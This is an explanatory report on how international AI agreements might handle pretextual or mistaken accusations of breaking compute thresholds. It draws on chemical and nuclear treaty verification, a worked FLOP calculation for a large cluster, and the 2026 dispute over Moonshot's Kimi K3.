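# Institutional safeguards against politically motivated accusations in AI agreements

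## Politically motivated accusations and the safeguards against them

An AI agreement is a commitment between states to limit or disclose some kind of AI development or use. One frequent proposal is a compute threshold, which caps the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that anyone may use to train one AI model. States that accept such a cap will watch one another, and at some point one will accuse another of breaking it. The accusation may be correct, or it may be an honest mistake. It may also come from a government that cares little about the cap and wants access to a rival's laboratories or an excuse to leave the agreement. Negotiators of chemical, nuclear and biological weapons treaties faced the same problem and tried various rules to discourage cynical accusations without deterring honest ones.

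### Charges, findings and motives

An accusation is one party's claim that another has broken the agreement. A finding of noncompliance is a formal conclusion that a party has broken it, made by a body that the agreement authorises to do so. The two are easy to confuse when the accuser is powerful. In 2024 the US government concluded that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and it imposed sanctions. But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty banning such weapons, had not officially investigated the matter, as Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*. The US conclusion may well have been correct, but it was an accusation, not a finding of noncompliance.

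A genuine accusation comes from a party that correctly believes a violation took place and wants it dealt with. A mistaken accusation is just as sincere but wrong. AI activity is easy to misread from outside. For example, analysts might see a new data centre drawing a lot of power, conclude that it is training a banned model, and learn months later that it was running an ordinary chatbot. A party makes a pretextual accusation for some purpose other than resolving a real compliance concern.

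A politically motivated accusation can still be true. Wasil credits Iranian whistleblowers with exposing the secret nuclear programme that Iran was running around the turn of the century. The group that made the accusation public in 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, was an exile movement that wanted the government overthrown. It had a strong motive to accuse the government, but it was right. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, investigated and found Iran in violation.

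Cases like this are probably not rare, because rivals tend to be the ones looking for violations. Inspectors searching for secret nuclear sites rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. A rule that discounted every charge from a hostile government would discard much of the evidence. Motives can also be mixed, as when a defence ministry sincerely believes a charge that the trade ministry likes mainly because it would hurt a competitor. Outsiders can examine evidence much more easily than motives, which is a reason to base most safeguards on evidence and consider motive only in the unusual case where records show that the accuser knew the charge was false.

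### What an accuser can gain

The most obvious benefit a state could seek from a politically motivated accusation is access to secrets. An inspection lets foreign experts into a building they could not otherwise enter, and AI training methods, code and models are valuable and easy to copy. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, warns that a verifier with its own frontier labs (developers of the most advanced models) could use an inspection to spy on rivals' methods. It proposes countries without such labs, including Australia, as more credible verifiers, though it concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Arms control offers another safeguard called managed access, in which negotiated limits on what inspectors see protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. Baker expects that secure, privacy-preserving ways of inspecting AI chips would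 resolve much of the concern about exposing secrets. He also notes that states have accepted more sensitive disclosures before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

A country could gain from an accusation that only delays its rival. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If an accusation froze American development for two months while inspectors worked and China carried on, the United States would lose more than a quarter of that lead, whatever the inspectors found. Some Chinese experts already suspect this kind of motive. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who think American calls to slow AI down and American refusals to stop both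 aim to contain China. People who see a general call for restraint that way will presumably see a specific accusation the same way, even if it is true.

An accuser may also want a justification for leaving the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the former Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let a party withdraw if it disclosed the extraordinary events that led it to do so, and a party could convincingly cite another's cheating as such an event. Finke recommends including a similar exit in an AI agreement, with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. He assumes that reputation would be the main thing keeping great powers in the agreement. If so, an accusation that shifts the blame would make leaving less damaging to the accuser. Others may still dispute the withdrawal, though. The United Nations, for example, still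 does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

Another political motive for an accusation is to justify sanctions or force. In Iran's case, IAEA inspectors did their work before the agency made its finding and reported the country to the UN Security Council, and economic sanctions followed. A government already set on sanctions or a military strike would want its action to look just as legitimate without waiting for inspectors.

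### How a charge moves from concern to response

Suppose two states have accepted a compute threshold and one of them suspects a data centre in the other. The matter begins as a concern, when the accuser's national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and other remote collection) detect something odd. The accuser then needs corroboration, which is support from sources that are independent of one another. Satellite images and chip sales records that point to the same building count as two sources, while two intelligence services repeating one defector's account count as one. If the agreement has a bad-faith penalty, imposed on an accuser whose charge a competent body judges frivolous, abusive or knowingly false, it should also influence the accuser at this stage, because a government has to weigh the penalty before it speaks.

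The next step is a request for clarification, which the two sides may keep private. An electricity record and a list of customers could resolve many mistaken charges at this stage. The right of reply goes further by letting the accused party see the charge and the evidence, and answer before anyone issues a finding. Accusers often resist this for a legitimate reason, since showing a photograph or an intercept can reveal how they got it. A guilty state can also use the warning to remove evidence.

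If the answer doesn't satisfy the accuser, it can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The OPCW can launch one within 12 hours of notification. Treaties differ on whether a council must vote to approve the visit or can only stop it. An independent technical panel does most of its work at this stage. Its experts answer to neither side, decide what to measure within the access they have, and record what they saw, so that the finding does not rest on the accuser's account.

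A panel can issue a graded finding, which places its conclusion on a scale of evidential strength or seriousness, rather than a verdict of guilty or not guilty. If it thinks a violation likely but cannot prove it, it can then say so. Without grades, it has to clear a state it suspects or condemn one on thin evidence, and either choice gives somebody a grievance. The experts may not make the final decision, however. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, has experts inspect while an Executive Council decides whether a violation occurred. If governments fill such a council, politics can still influence the decision after the inspection is over.

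The last stage is the response. Under that draft, the Council can order extra monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware, or refer the matter to the United Nations. The IAEA and the OPCW have weaker powers, and both rely on the Security Council and member states for enforcement. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges after finding it in violation, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria and held a veto. The case shows that states can act in bad faith to protect a violator as well as to accuse. A penalty for accusing in bad faith would also be imposed at this stage if the charge proved to be invented.

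The need for speed conflicts with several of these protections. The draft treaty sets deadlines of hours and days, in the hope that parties will wait for a ruling before taking what it calls Protective Actions. That makes sense when a training run may finish within weeks, but a state with one day to reply cannot answer an accusation in much detail. The drafters also admit that no agreement can stop a party from doing what it thinks its security requires. An accuser can bypass the procedure by calling a press conference and going straight to sanctions, in which case no panel assesses the charge. A good procedure can at most make this look suspicious, because other governments will ask why the accuser did not call in the inspectors.

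### False alarms and missed violations

Every verification system must set a threshold for how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm. With the same evidence, a lower threshold means fewer missed violations but more false alarms against compliant states. If nearly all states comply, most alarms may be false, even in a careful system.

The lessons from nuclear history are mostly about the danger of failing to detect violations. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest widely used systems. An earlier system focused on sites that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the rules.

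Writers on AI verification have largely applied this lesson. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a violator with billions of dollars to spend on evasion and aims to make cheating vastly more expensive, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. It does not address enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also stops at detection, without specifying the response. These limits are sensible for technical work, but a dishonest accuser poses a different problem from a dishonest developer, and better detectors solve only part of it.

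Too much protection for the accused has also caused problems. If a single objection can halt a case, it blocks true accusations as well as pretextual ones. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies by Wasil and colleagues, attributes gridlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, to its consensus rules. It also argues that the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of a formal verification protocol allowed cases of noncompliance.

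Better evidence eases the trade-off by reducing both kinds of error at once, and the outlook for obtaining it is fairly good. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether others are complying. It concludes that checks on AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. These checks would need special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified facility that can run computations without revealing private data. The same equipment would let an innocent state prove its innocence, which would make a false charge much less effective.

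The other remedy is to require stronger evidence at each stage of an accusation. A weak suspicion can justify a question, but an inspection should require more evidence, and a finding of violation should require much more. Most false alarms would then lead to nothing worse than a letter and some irritation. This helps least against an accuser who is after secrets, since that accuser only needs enough evidence to get an inspection.

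### Where AI agreements stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding AI agreement lets one state send inspectors into another. So far there are only talks, pledges and calls for something firmer.

The United States and China have gone further than any other pair of countries. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI, according to Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Each government published its own version of the agreement, and ChinaTechNews reprinted both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House version refers to "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese version refers to AI and promises it "in" November. Even small differences like these can start disputes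 about compliance. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

According to Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account appears in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report that mentions no session of the dialogue. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

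The Paris Call of 9 November had more signatories but required less of them. The Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China are not on the list. Developers promise shutdown mechanisms and, "where appropriate", support for outside evaluation. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers with reasonable grounds for concern. The text does not provide for states to inspect one another. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the text is too weak.

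Two weeks later in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries need common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also pointed to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to give all countries the same evidence. Shared evidence would help any future technical panel, but providing it is very different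 from judging accusations between states.

In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Founding an organisation is a much smaller step than accepting a limit on AI and letting inspectors check it. Research on that larger step now includes work by authors from both the United States and China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what the two countries could verify together and where the limits lie.

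Accusations have already begun. In the same remarks, Bessent praised the Shenzhen understanding and spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. A government could perhaps use the new incident channel to raise a complaint like that as a concern or a request for clarification. But the two governments have not agreed on an inspector to call or a body to rule on the answer.

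## Why AI activity is easy to misread or misrepresent as a violation

Outsiders can observe an AI project's building much more easily than the work inside it. Satellites can photograph the construction site, substation and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Planning documents and power lines roughly indicate the electricity supply. Sales records show many of the chips a company bought, but not smuggled ones, and fast cables between two sites suggest they may work together. An inspector inside the building can also count the chips and see how they are connected. None of this evidence directly shows what the chips calculate, which is what a compute threshold restricts.

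Arms control inspectors have faced a similar problem. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two had an identical first stage. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Nobody has yet found an equally reliable physical sign of a forbidden training run.

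### Why the same signs fit permitted and forbidden work

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs better. Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Both can use the same chips, draw the same power and give off the same heat. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that serve a chatbot, and a chatbot's power use tends to follow its users' waking hours. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that sorting workloads by power use would be difficult if a state were trying to disguise them. Some training also looks like inference even when nobody is disguising it. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by practising on problems, the chips may spend most of their time generating answers.

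A cap on training may also fail to limit the abilities a rival fears. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a model can gain new abilities by using more computation when it answers, without any new training run. A rival that saw a sudden jump in ability might wrongly conclude that someone had broken the cap.

Thresholds usually apply to a single run, but a cluster of 100,000 chips can use much the same amount of electricity whether it is working on one enormous model or hundreds of small experiments. Observers could therefore mistake the experiments for one large run. They could also miss a large run that is split between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together. But a company might link sites of that size simply to serve customers in different cities,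 and from outside it would look as if it were hiding a large run. If several firms or countries did share a run, the parties would also have to decide whose total it counted towards.

Military computing is harder still, because secrecy may prevent the owner from explaining it. The US supercomputer El Capitan has more than 40,000 accelerator chips and could train AI models, but its main job is to simulate nuclear weapons. The United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine its programs to confirm this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that states could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Without that rule, cheats would refuse every time, but the rule also gives a dishonest accuser a reason to pick the site that its rival is least able to open. Harack and colleagues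 recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would help more with new buildings than with existing ones.

Some disputes would remain even if inspectors saw everything, because they are about definitions. Suppose an agreement bans training models to deceive people. Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive so they can test ways of catching it, and whether this breaks the ban depends on its wording. Even basic terms are unsettled. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments' versions of the September agreement differ over "super intelligence", although the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term.

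The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to treating data centres like missiles. It is a weaker objection to a cap on a single very large training run, because such a run needs a lot of hardware that inspectors can count.

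### A worked example: one cluster and one threshold

The American company xAI opened its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It has expanded the site since, but the original size makes the arithmetic easy. Nvidia rates each H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. A 30-day month has 2.592 million seconds, so the most the cluster could do in a month is:

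100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × (2.592 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose the agreement caps any single run at 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure California's law uses to define a frontier model. The cluster would pass the cap in 12 days at its rated speed.

Real clusters run much slower than their rated maximum, because chips wait for data, wait for one another and sometimes break. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that goes into useful arithmetic. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained the largest Llama 3 model. For Colossus the dividing line is 39%, so an accuser and a defender could each take a figure from Meta's range and reach opposite verdicts.

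| Assumption about the month's work | Largest single run, in FLOP | Verdict under a 10²⁶ cap |
|---|---|---|
| One run on all chips, 43% utilisation | 1.10 × 10²⁶ | Violation |
| One run on all chips, 38% utilisation | 0.97 × 10²⁶ | Compliant |
| One run on two-thirds of the chips, 43% utilisation | 0.73 × 10²⁶ | Compliant |
| Ten equal, unrelated runs, 43% utilisation | 0.11 × 10²⁶ | Compliant |
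| Inference only | None | Compliant |
| One run in 8-bit arithmetic, 30% utilisation | 1.54 × 10²⁶ | Violation |

The last row is higher because an H100's rated speed doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers now use for training. An analyst who had only a power estimate would also have to guess the type of chip. Nvidia's later B200 does roughly 60% more arithmetic per watt, so the same electricity could support a larger run.

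Whether a run has violated the cap also depends on how long it has been going. A single run would cross the cap after about 27 days at 43% utilisation, and after about 31 days at 38%. An inspector who arrived on day 29 would need to know the utilisation quite precisely to say whether a violation had happened yet.

The example is close to the threshold, where this kind of ambiguity is worst. A cluster a tenth of the size would need almost four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, even at its full rated speed. If someone accused its owner of reaching that total in a month, a count of the chips would refute the charge, provided no other site had been used.

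### What the verification methods can settle

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. They think states could eventually become confident about compliance by combining them, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested, so nobody can know how often they would raise false alarms in real use. The table gives their view of each method's readiness and lists ways it could produce a wrong answer.

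| Method | Readiness | Possible source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Some versions are common, but using them for verification poses unsolved problems | A supplier or owner tampers with the chip, so its records are false |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware | Analysts cannot match the traffic to the declared job |
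| Power meters and other sensors, plus repeat runs of declared work | Could fit existing chips; analysis has unsolved problems and probably needs separate trusted clusters | Analysts expect the wrong power use or utilisation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement | The insider misunderstands the project, or all the insiders stay loyal |
| Staff interviews | Already have precedents | A liar seems honest, or a nervous employee seems to be lying |
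| National intelligence | Already has precedents | Other countries cannot easily check the source |

Under the sensor method, an honest operator could come under suspicion. A data centre declares its jobs, and a verifier reruns samples of them on a trusted cluster to check the declarations. The verifier then adds up the chip time the jobs account for and checks whether the remainder is enough for a forbidden run. The original Colossus had 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If declared jobs accounted for 90% of them, 7.2 million would be left, which at 40% utilisation is enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is harmless under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP but suspicious under a cap of 10²⁵, even if the missing hours were only crashes and idle time. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of utilisation and power use among the open research problems.

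One way around this is to change the hardware so that forbidden work becomes impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a chatbot's text but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a big training run. Inspectors would check the cables instead of interpreting the workload, which makes this one of the more promising ideas for avoiding false accusations. However, the slow links would also make it harder to use the same chips for permitted training.

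Few of the technical methods are ready. Most of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* need years of research, although it argues that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. It estimates that engineers would need less than two years to design and test one add-on security processor that would compare a chip's memory with its declared job. Harack and colleagues expect that it will take a few years of serious effort to make rules on data-centre computations verifiable. They think that monitoring from outside, without the other state's cooperation, is of limited use for such rules. The more recent paper by Shih and colleagues groups the options into human oversight, technical proof and controls on infrastructure, and says that some are more mature than others.

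Confidentiality is a problem for nearly all of these methods, because the data that would clear a company may also contain its most valuable secrets. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, presents privacy-preserving computation as a promising solution. One state runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the result is correct without seeing the data. But the result depends on the data the state supplies, so even a perfect proof about its declared chips would not rebut a charge that it had hidden others.

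### More assurance can expose more secrets

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks better technology could even make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a pact requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a set size. To verify compliance, a monitor might want chip counts, network layouts and records of use, but the same information could show how fast a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses.

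An inspected state that fears spying restricts what it shares, which leaves some doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement cite this doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. Better analysis, including by AI, speeds up this cycle. It helps a monitor detect forbidden runs, but it also lets the monitor infer more from records that looked harmless when the state released them.

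Daley's main historical example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than calculations. The treaty that followed left out underground tests.

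American opponents of a wider nuclear test ban were also right that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. The same could happen with a compute threshold, because someone can always imagine a training run spread a little more thinly. People can misuse a genuine doubt, so proving that a technical concern is real does not prove that the person raising it is sincere.

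The cycle has been argued for but not measured. It would slow down if monitors could check compliance without learning much else. Daley wants systems that let the inspected state confirm what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Recent work has reduced leaks of such extra information in six limited tasks, but he says it is still conjecture that the approach would hold up against a hostile state. The approach also would not stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

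Daley's more practical proposal is to test the doubts before anyone uses them in a dispute. Researchers would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to simulate, disclose their funding, repeat one another's tests and publish ranges of uncertainty. A panel trusted by both sides would handle the sensitive cases. A government that wanted more access would have to point to a tested weakness rather than an imagined one. Daley admits this wouldn't work if the parties distrusted the panel, but it would at least make a weak pretext easier to recognise.

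Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both have experience in nuclear weapons policy, argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026) that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. This becomes harder for governments as the possible harm from a technology grows. American planners never quite stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and Panda and McKeon see a similar fear today that an adversary will cross a key AI threshold first. They add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, although technology also limited it.

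This warning seems to conflict with much of the technical research. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss, and that algorithms may improve quickly. Such pessimism is sensible when designing a monitoring system, which should work against a capable cheat, but it is a bad way to judge a particular accusation. If a state could have hidden a training run across twenty sites, that is a reason to look at the sites, but it is hardly evidence that the state did so.

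### The 2026 accusations against Moonshot

The United States and China have already had a dispute of this kind, though not over an AI agreement. On 22 July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a more advanced one. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that one official, Michael Kratsios, named Claude Fable 5, made by the American company Anthropic, as the target of a large-scale distillation effort. *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reports that the US government was also investigating whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia GB300 chips accessed outside China.

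Researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the distillation charge, and some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House account, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026), though his company has a commercial interest in how such disputes turn out. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that China rejected the claims and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently.

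Both charges are hard for outsiders to judge. A company that collects a model's answers for distillation can look like any large customer asking many questions. Even a strong resemblance between two models would not prove distillation, because developers can accidentally train on AI-generated text, which is all over the internet. Anthropic's account records and Moonshot's training data would be much better evidence. But publishing the records could show future offenders how Anthropic detects them, and releasing the training data could reveal how Moonshot builds its models.

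Rental contracts and data-centre logs might show who used the GB300 chips. Whether that use was illegal would depend on the wording of American export rules, which China never agreed to. The accusations could have come from an official who was sure of the facts, who was mistaken, or who wanted leverage in trade talks, and the public evidence does not show which.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions while the Commerce Department was still investigating access to the chips, according to Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026). Analysts told Reuters that the dispute could endanger an AI dialogue planned for September. One of them, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought Chinese retaliation might also stop that month's meeting between Trump and Xi. Beijing was considering whether to respond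 by restricting foreign users' access to Chinese models.

The September summit went ahead and produced the incident channel, so the accusations did not end the safety talks, though they may have made the talks slower or less ambitious.

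## Chemical Weapons Convention: any member can demand an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons among its members since 1997. It also gives every member an unusually strong right to demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, including a military base or a private factory. The accused state has no right to refuse. The negotiators knew that governments might misuse this right, so they added several checks, most of which apply after the inspectors have set out. How well the checks work is still unknown, because no member appears ever to have demanded a challenge inspection.

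### Asking first

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, members should first try to settle a doubt between themselves. A state that receives a question has 10 days to answer it and must explain how its answer resolves the matter. The accuser can also go through the Executive Council, 41 member states that supervise the staff of the OPCW. The Council must pass the question on within 24 hours and forward the answer within 24 hours of receiving it. If the accuser finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the evidence and write a factual report. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the accuser can request a special session of the whole membership.

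Writing directly to the other government is more discreet, because the Council must tell every member about any request for clarification. A government that mainly wanted publicity might choose the Council for that reason.

An accuser can also request an inspection without asking questions first. The convention says only that states "should" ask first, and it leaves their right to an inspection intact. Developing countries have argued that an inspection should be a last resort, while developed countries say that asking is optional. Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer who wrote a chapter in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), thinks the developed countries are legally correct. Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002) reports a group of experts' view that many governments would take a sudden request as an insult.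 Asking first, though, warns a guilty state.

### The blocking vote

The accuser sends its request to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. The request must name the accused state, describe the type of site, identify the rules that the state may have broken and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The accuser can withhold the exact location at first, but must disclose it early enough for the Director-General to give the accused state 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.

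Members must refrain from unfounded requests, but the Convention sets no minimum standard of evidence. According to Tucker, a "concern" is enough, and the accuser doesn't have to reveal its sources. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, helps the accuser fix it if necessary, and starts preparing the inspection.

The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention, and only by a three-quarter majority of all its members. The Council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, but the threshold stays at 31, so their exclusion makes an inspection harder to block, as does any other member's abstention or absence.

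| Which of the two parties sit on the Council | Members who may vote | Votes needed to stop the inspection | Members who can save it by not voting to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41 | 31 | 11 |
| One | 40 | 31 | 10 |
| Both | 39 | 31 | 9 |

The United States and Iran both had seats on the Council in 2024–25, according to the OPCW's membership list. If the United States had demanded an inspection in Iran, the nine other Western group members could have let it go ahead by not voting against it, even if all 30 remaining members had voted to stop it. If Iran had demanded an inspection in the United States, it would also have needed only nine members not to vote against it.

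The deadline makes blocking even harder. In 2002 many Council representatives worked in Brussels rather than at OPCW headquarters in The Hague, and Tucker doubted that they could all get instructions from their governments in time. If only 30 turned up, they could not stop an inspection even by voting unanimously. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs a vote to approve it.

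A blocking vote could stop a request so absurd that most of the world's regions would agree to reject it within half a day. It would do little to stop an accuser who could point to a slight but real anomaly, such as a data centre using more electricity than its owner can immediately explain.

### Access to the site

After the inspectors land, the accused state can negotiate over the exact boundary of the site, but it must get them to a boundary within 36 hours and let them inside within 108 hours. Counting the 12 hours' notice before they land, the state has about five days to prepare. The inspection can last up to 84 consecutive hours, unless the state agrees to extend it.

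During the wait, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles, but not personal cars, so someone could drive away with incriminating documents. Asada is not very worried about the five-day delay, because other specialists believe that modern equipment can find traces of a chemical agent in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. AI development leaves fewer physical traces. Developers could probably delete training logs and model weights in a few hours, and they could send copies elsewhere over a network while inspectors watched the exits. An AI agreement with a similar delay would need some way to preserve records from the moment notice is given.

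Once inspectors are inside, managed access limits what they see. The accused state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Tucker suggests that at a commercial pilot plant, one inspector could walk through while the rest of the team waited at the door.

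These protections can make the evidence much weaker. In 2002 the OPCW required inspectors to analyse samples with "blinding" software, which hides part of the result to protect trade secrets. At the strictest of its five levels, the software reports only whether a chemical from the most tightly controlled list is present. A chemist cannot tell whether the match was exact, or even whether the machine was working. Privacy-preserving checks on AI chips would have the same problem unless both sides could test the checking equipment beforehand.

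National law can also obstruct an inspection. The Convention lets the accused state take its constitutional rules on searches into account, and in the United States officials may need a separate warrant for each owner who refuses entry. A 1998 US law also lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Asada points out in Thakur and Haru that using this power would breach the Convention.

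### The report and the abuse review

The inspectors write a preliminary report within 72 hours of finishing and a draft final report within 20 days. The accused state can comment on both. The inspectors don't have to accept the changes it proposes, but they may correct small factual errors. This gives the accused state a chance to answer before the Council considers the case, although by then the inspection has happened and the press may have covered it.

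The final report covers what the inspectors found and how much access and cooperation they received. This prevents a state from keeping inspectors out of half the buildings and then citing a report that mentions only that they found nothing. The Director-General sends the report to every member, along with assessments from the state that requested the inspection and the state that was inspected.

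The Council then considers whether a violation occurred, whether the request fell within the Convention's scope and whether the accuser abused its right to demand an inspection. It can clear the accused and still find that the accuser had a fair reason to be worried. This is useful because states would be reluctant to report honest suspicions if every inspection that found no violation counted as abuse.

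If the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether the accuser should bear any of the inspection's cost. This is the Convention's penalty for bad faith, and it is mild. A finding of abuse requires a two-thirds majority, or 28 of 41 members, and the Convention doesn't define abuse. The accuser and the accused can't vote on whether to block an inspection, but that rule doesn't apply here because both have a right to take part in the review. An accuser that loses may have to pay only for some flights, salaries and laboratory work. A government hoping to learn how a rival trains its best AI model would probably accept that expense.

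### The 2002 workshop and the British trials

No challenge inspection has ever taken place, so the best evidence of how one might go comes from rehearsals. In May 2002 the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, brought 28 experts from eight countries to Washington to talk through a fictional accusation, and Tucker edited the proceedings.

In the story, the United States suspected an invented country, D.I.R.E., of making chemical weapons at an industrial complex that produced farm chemicals. An American doctor had met a worker who told her about "gas warfare agents", but she didn't know his name. The United States had also intercepted a call in which two managers argued about a shortage of ingredients for a defence ministry order, and infrared images showed unusual activity at night. This evidence was enough to request an inspection, but it was far from proof. For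 example, the complex's waste-treatment plant ran around the clock, which might have explained some of the night-time activity.

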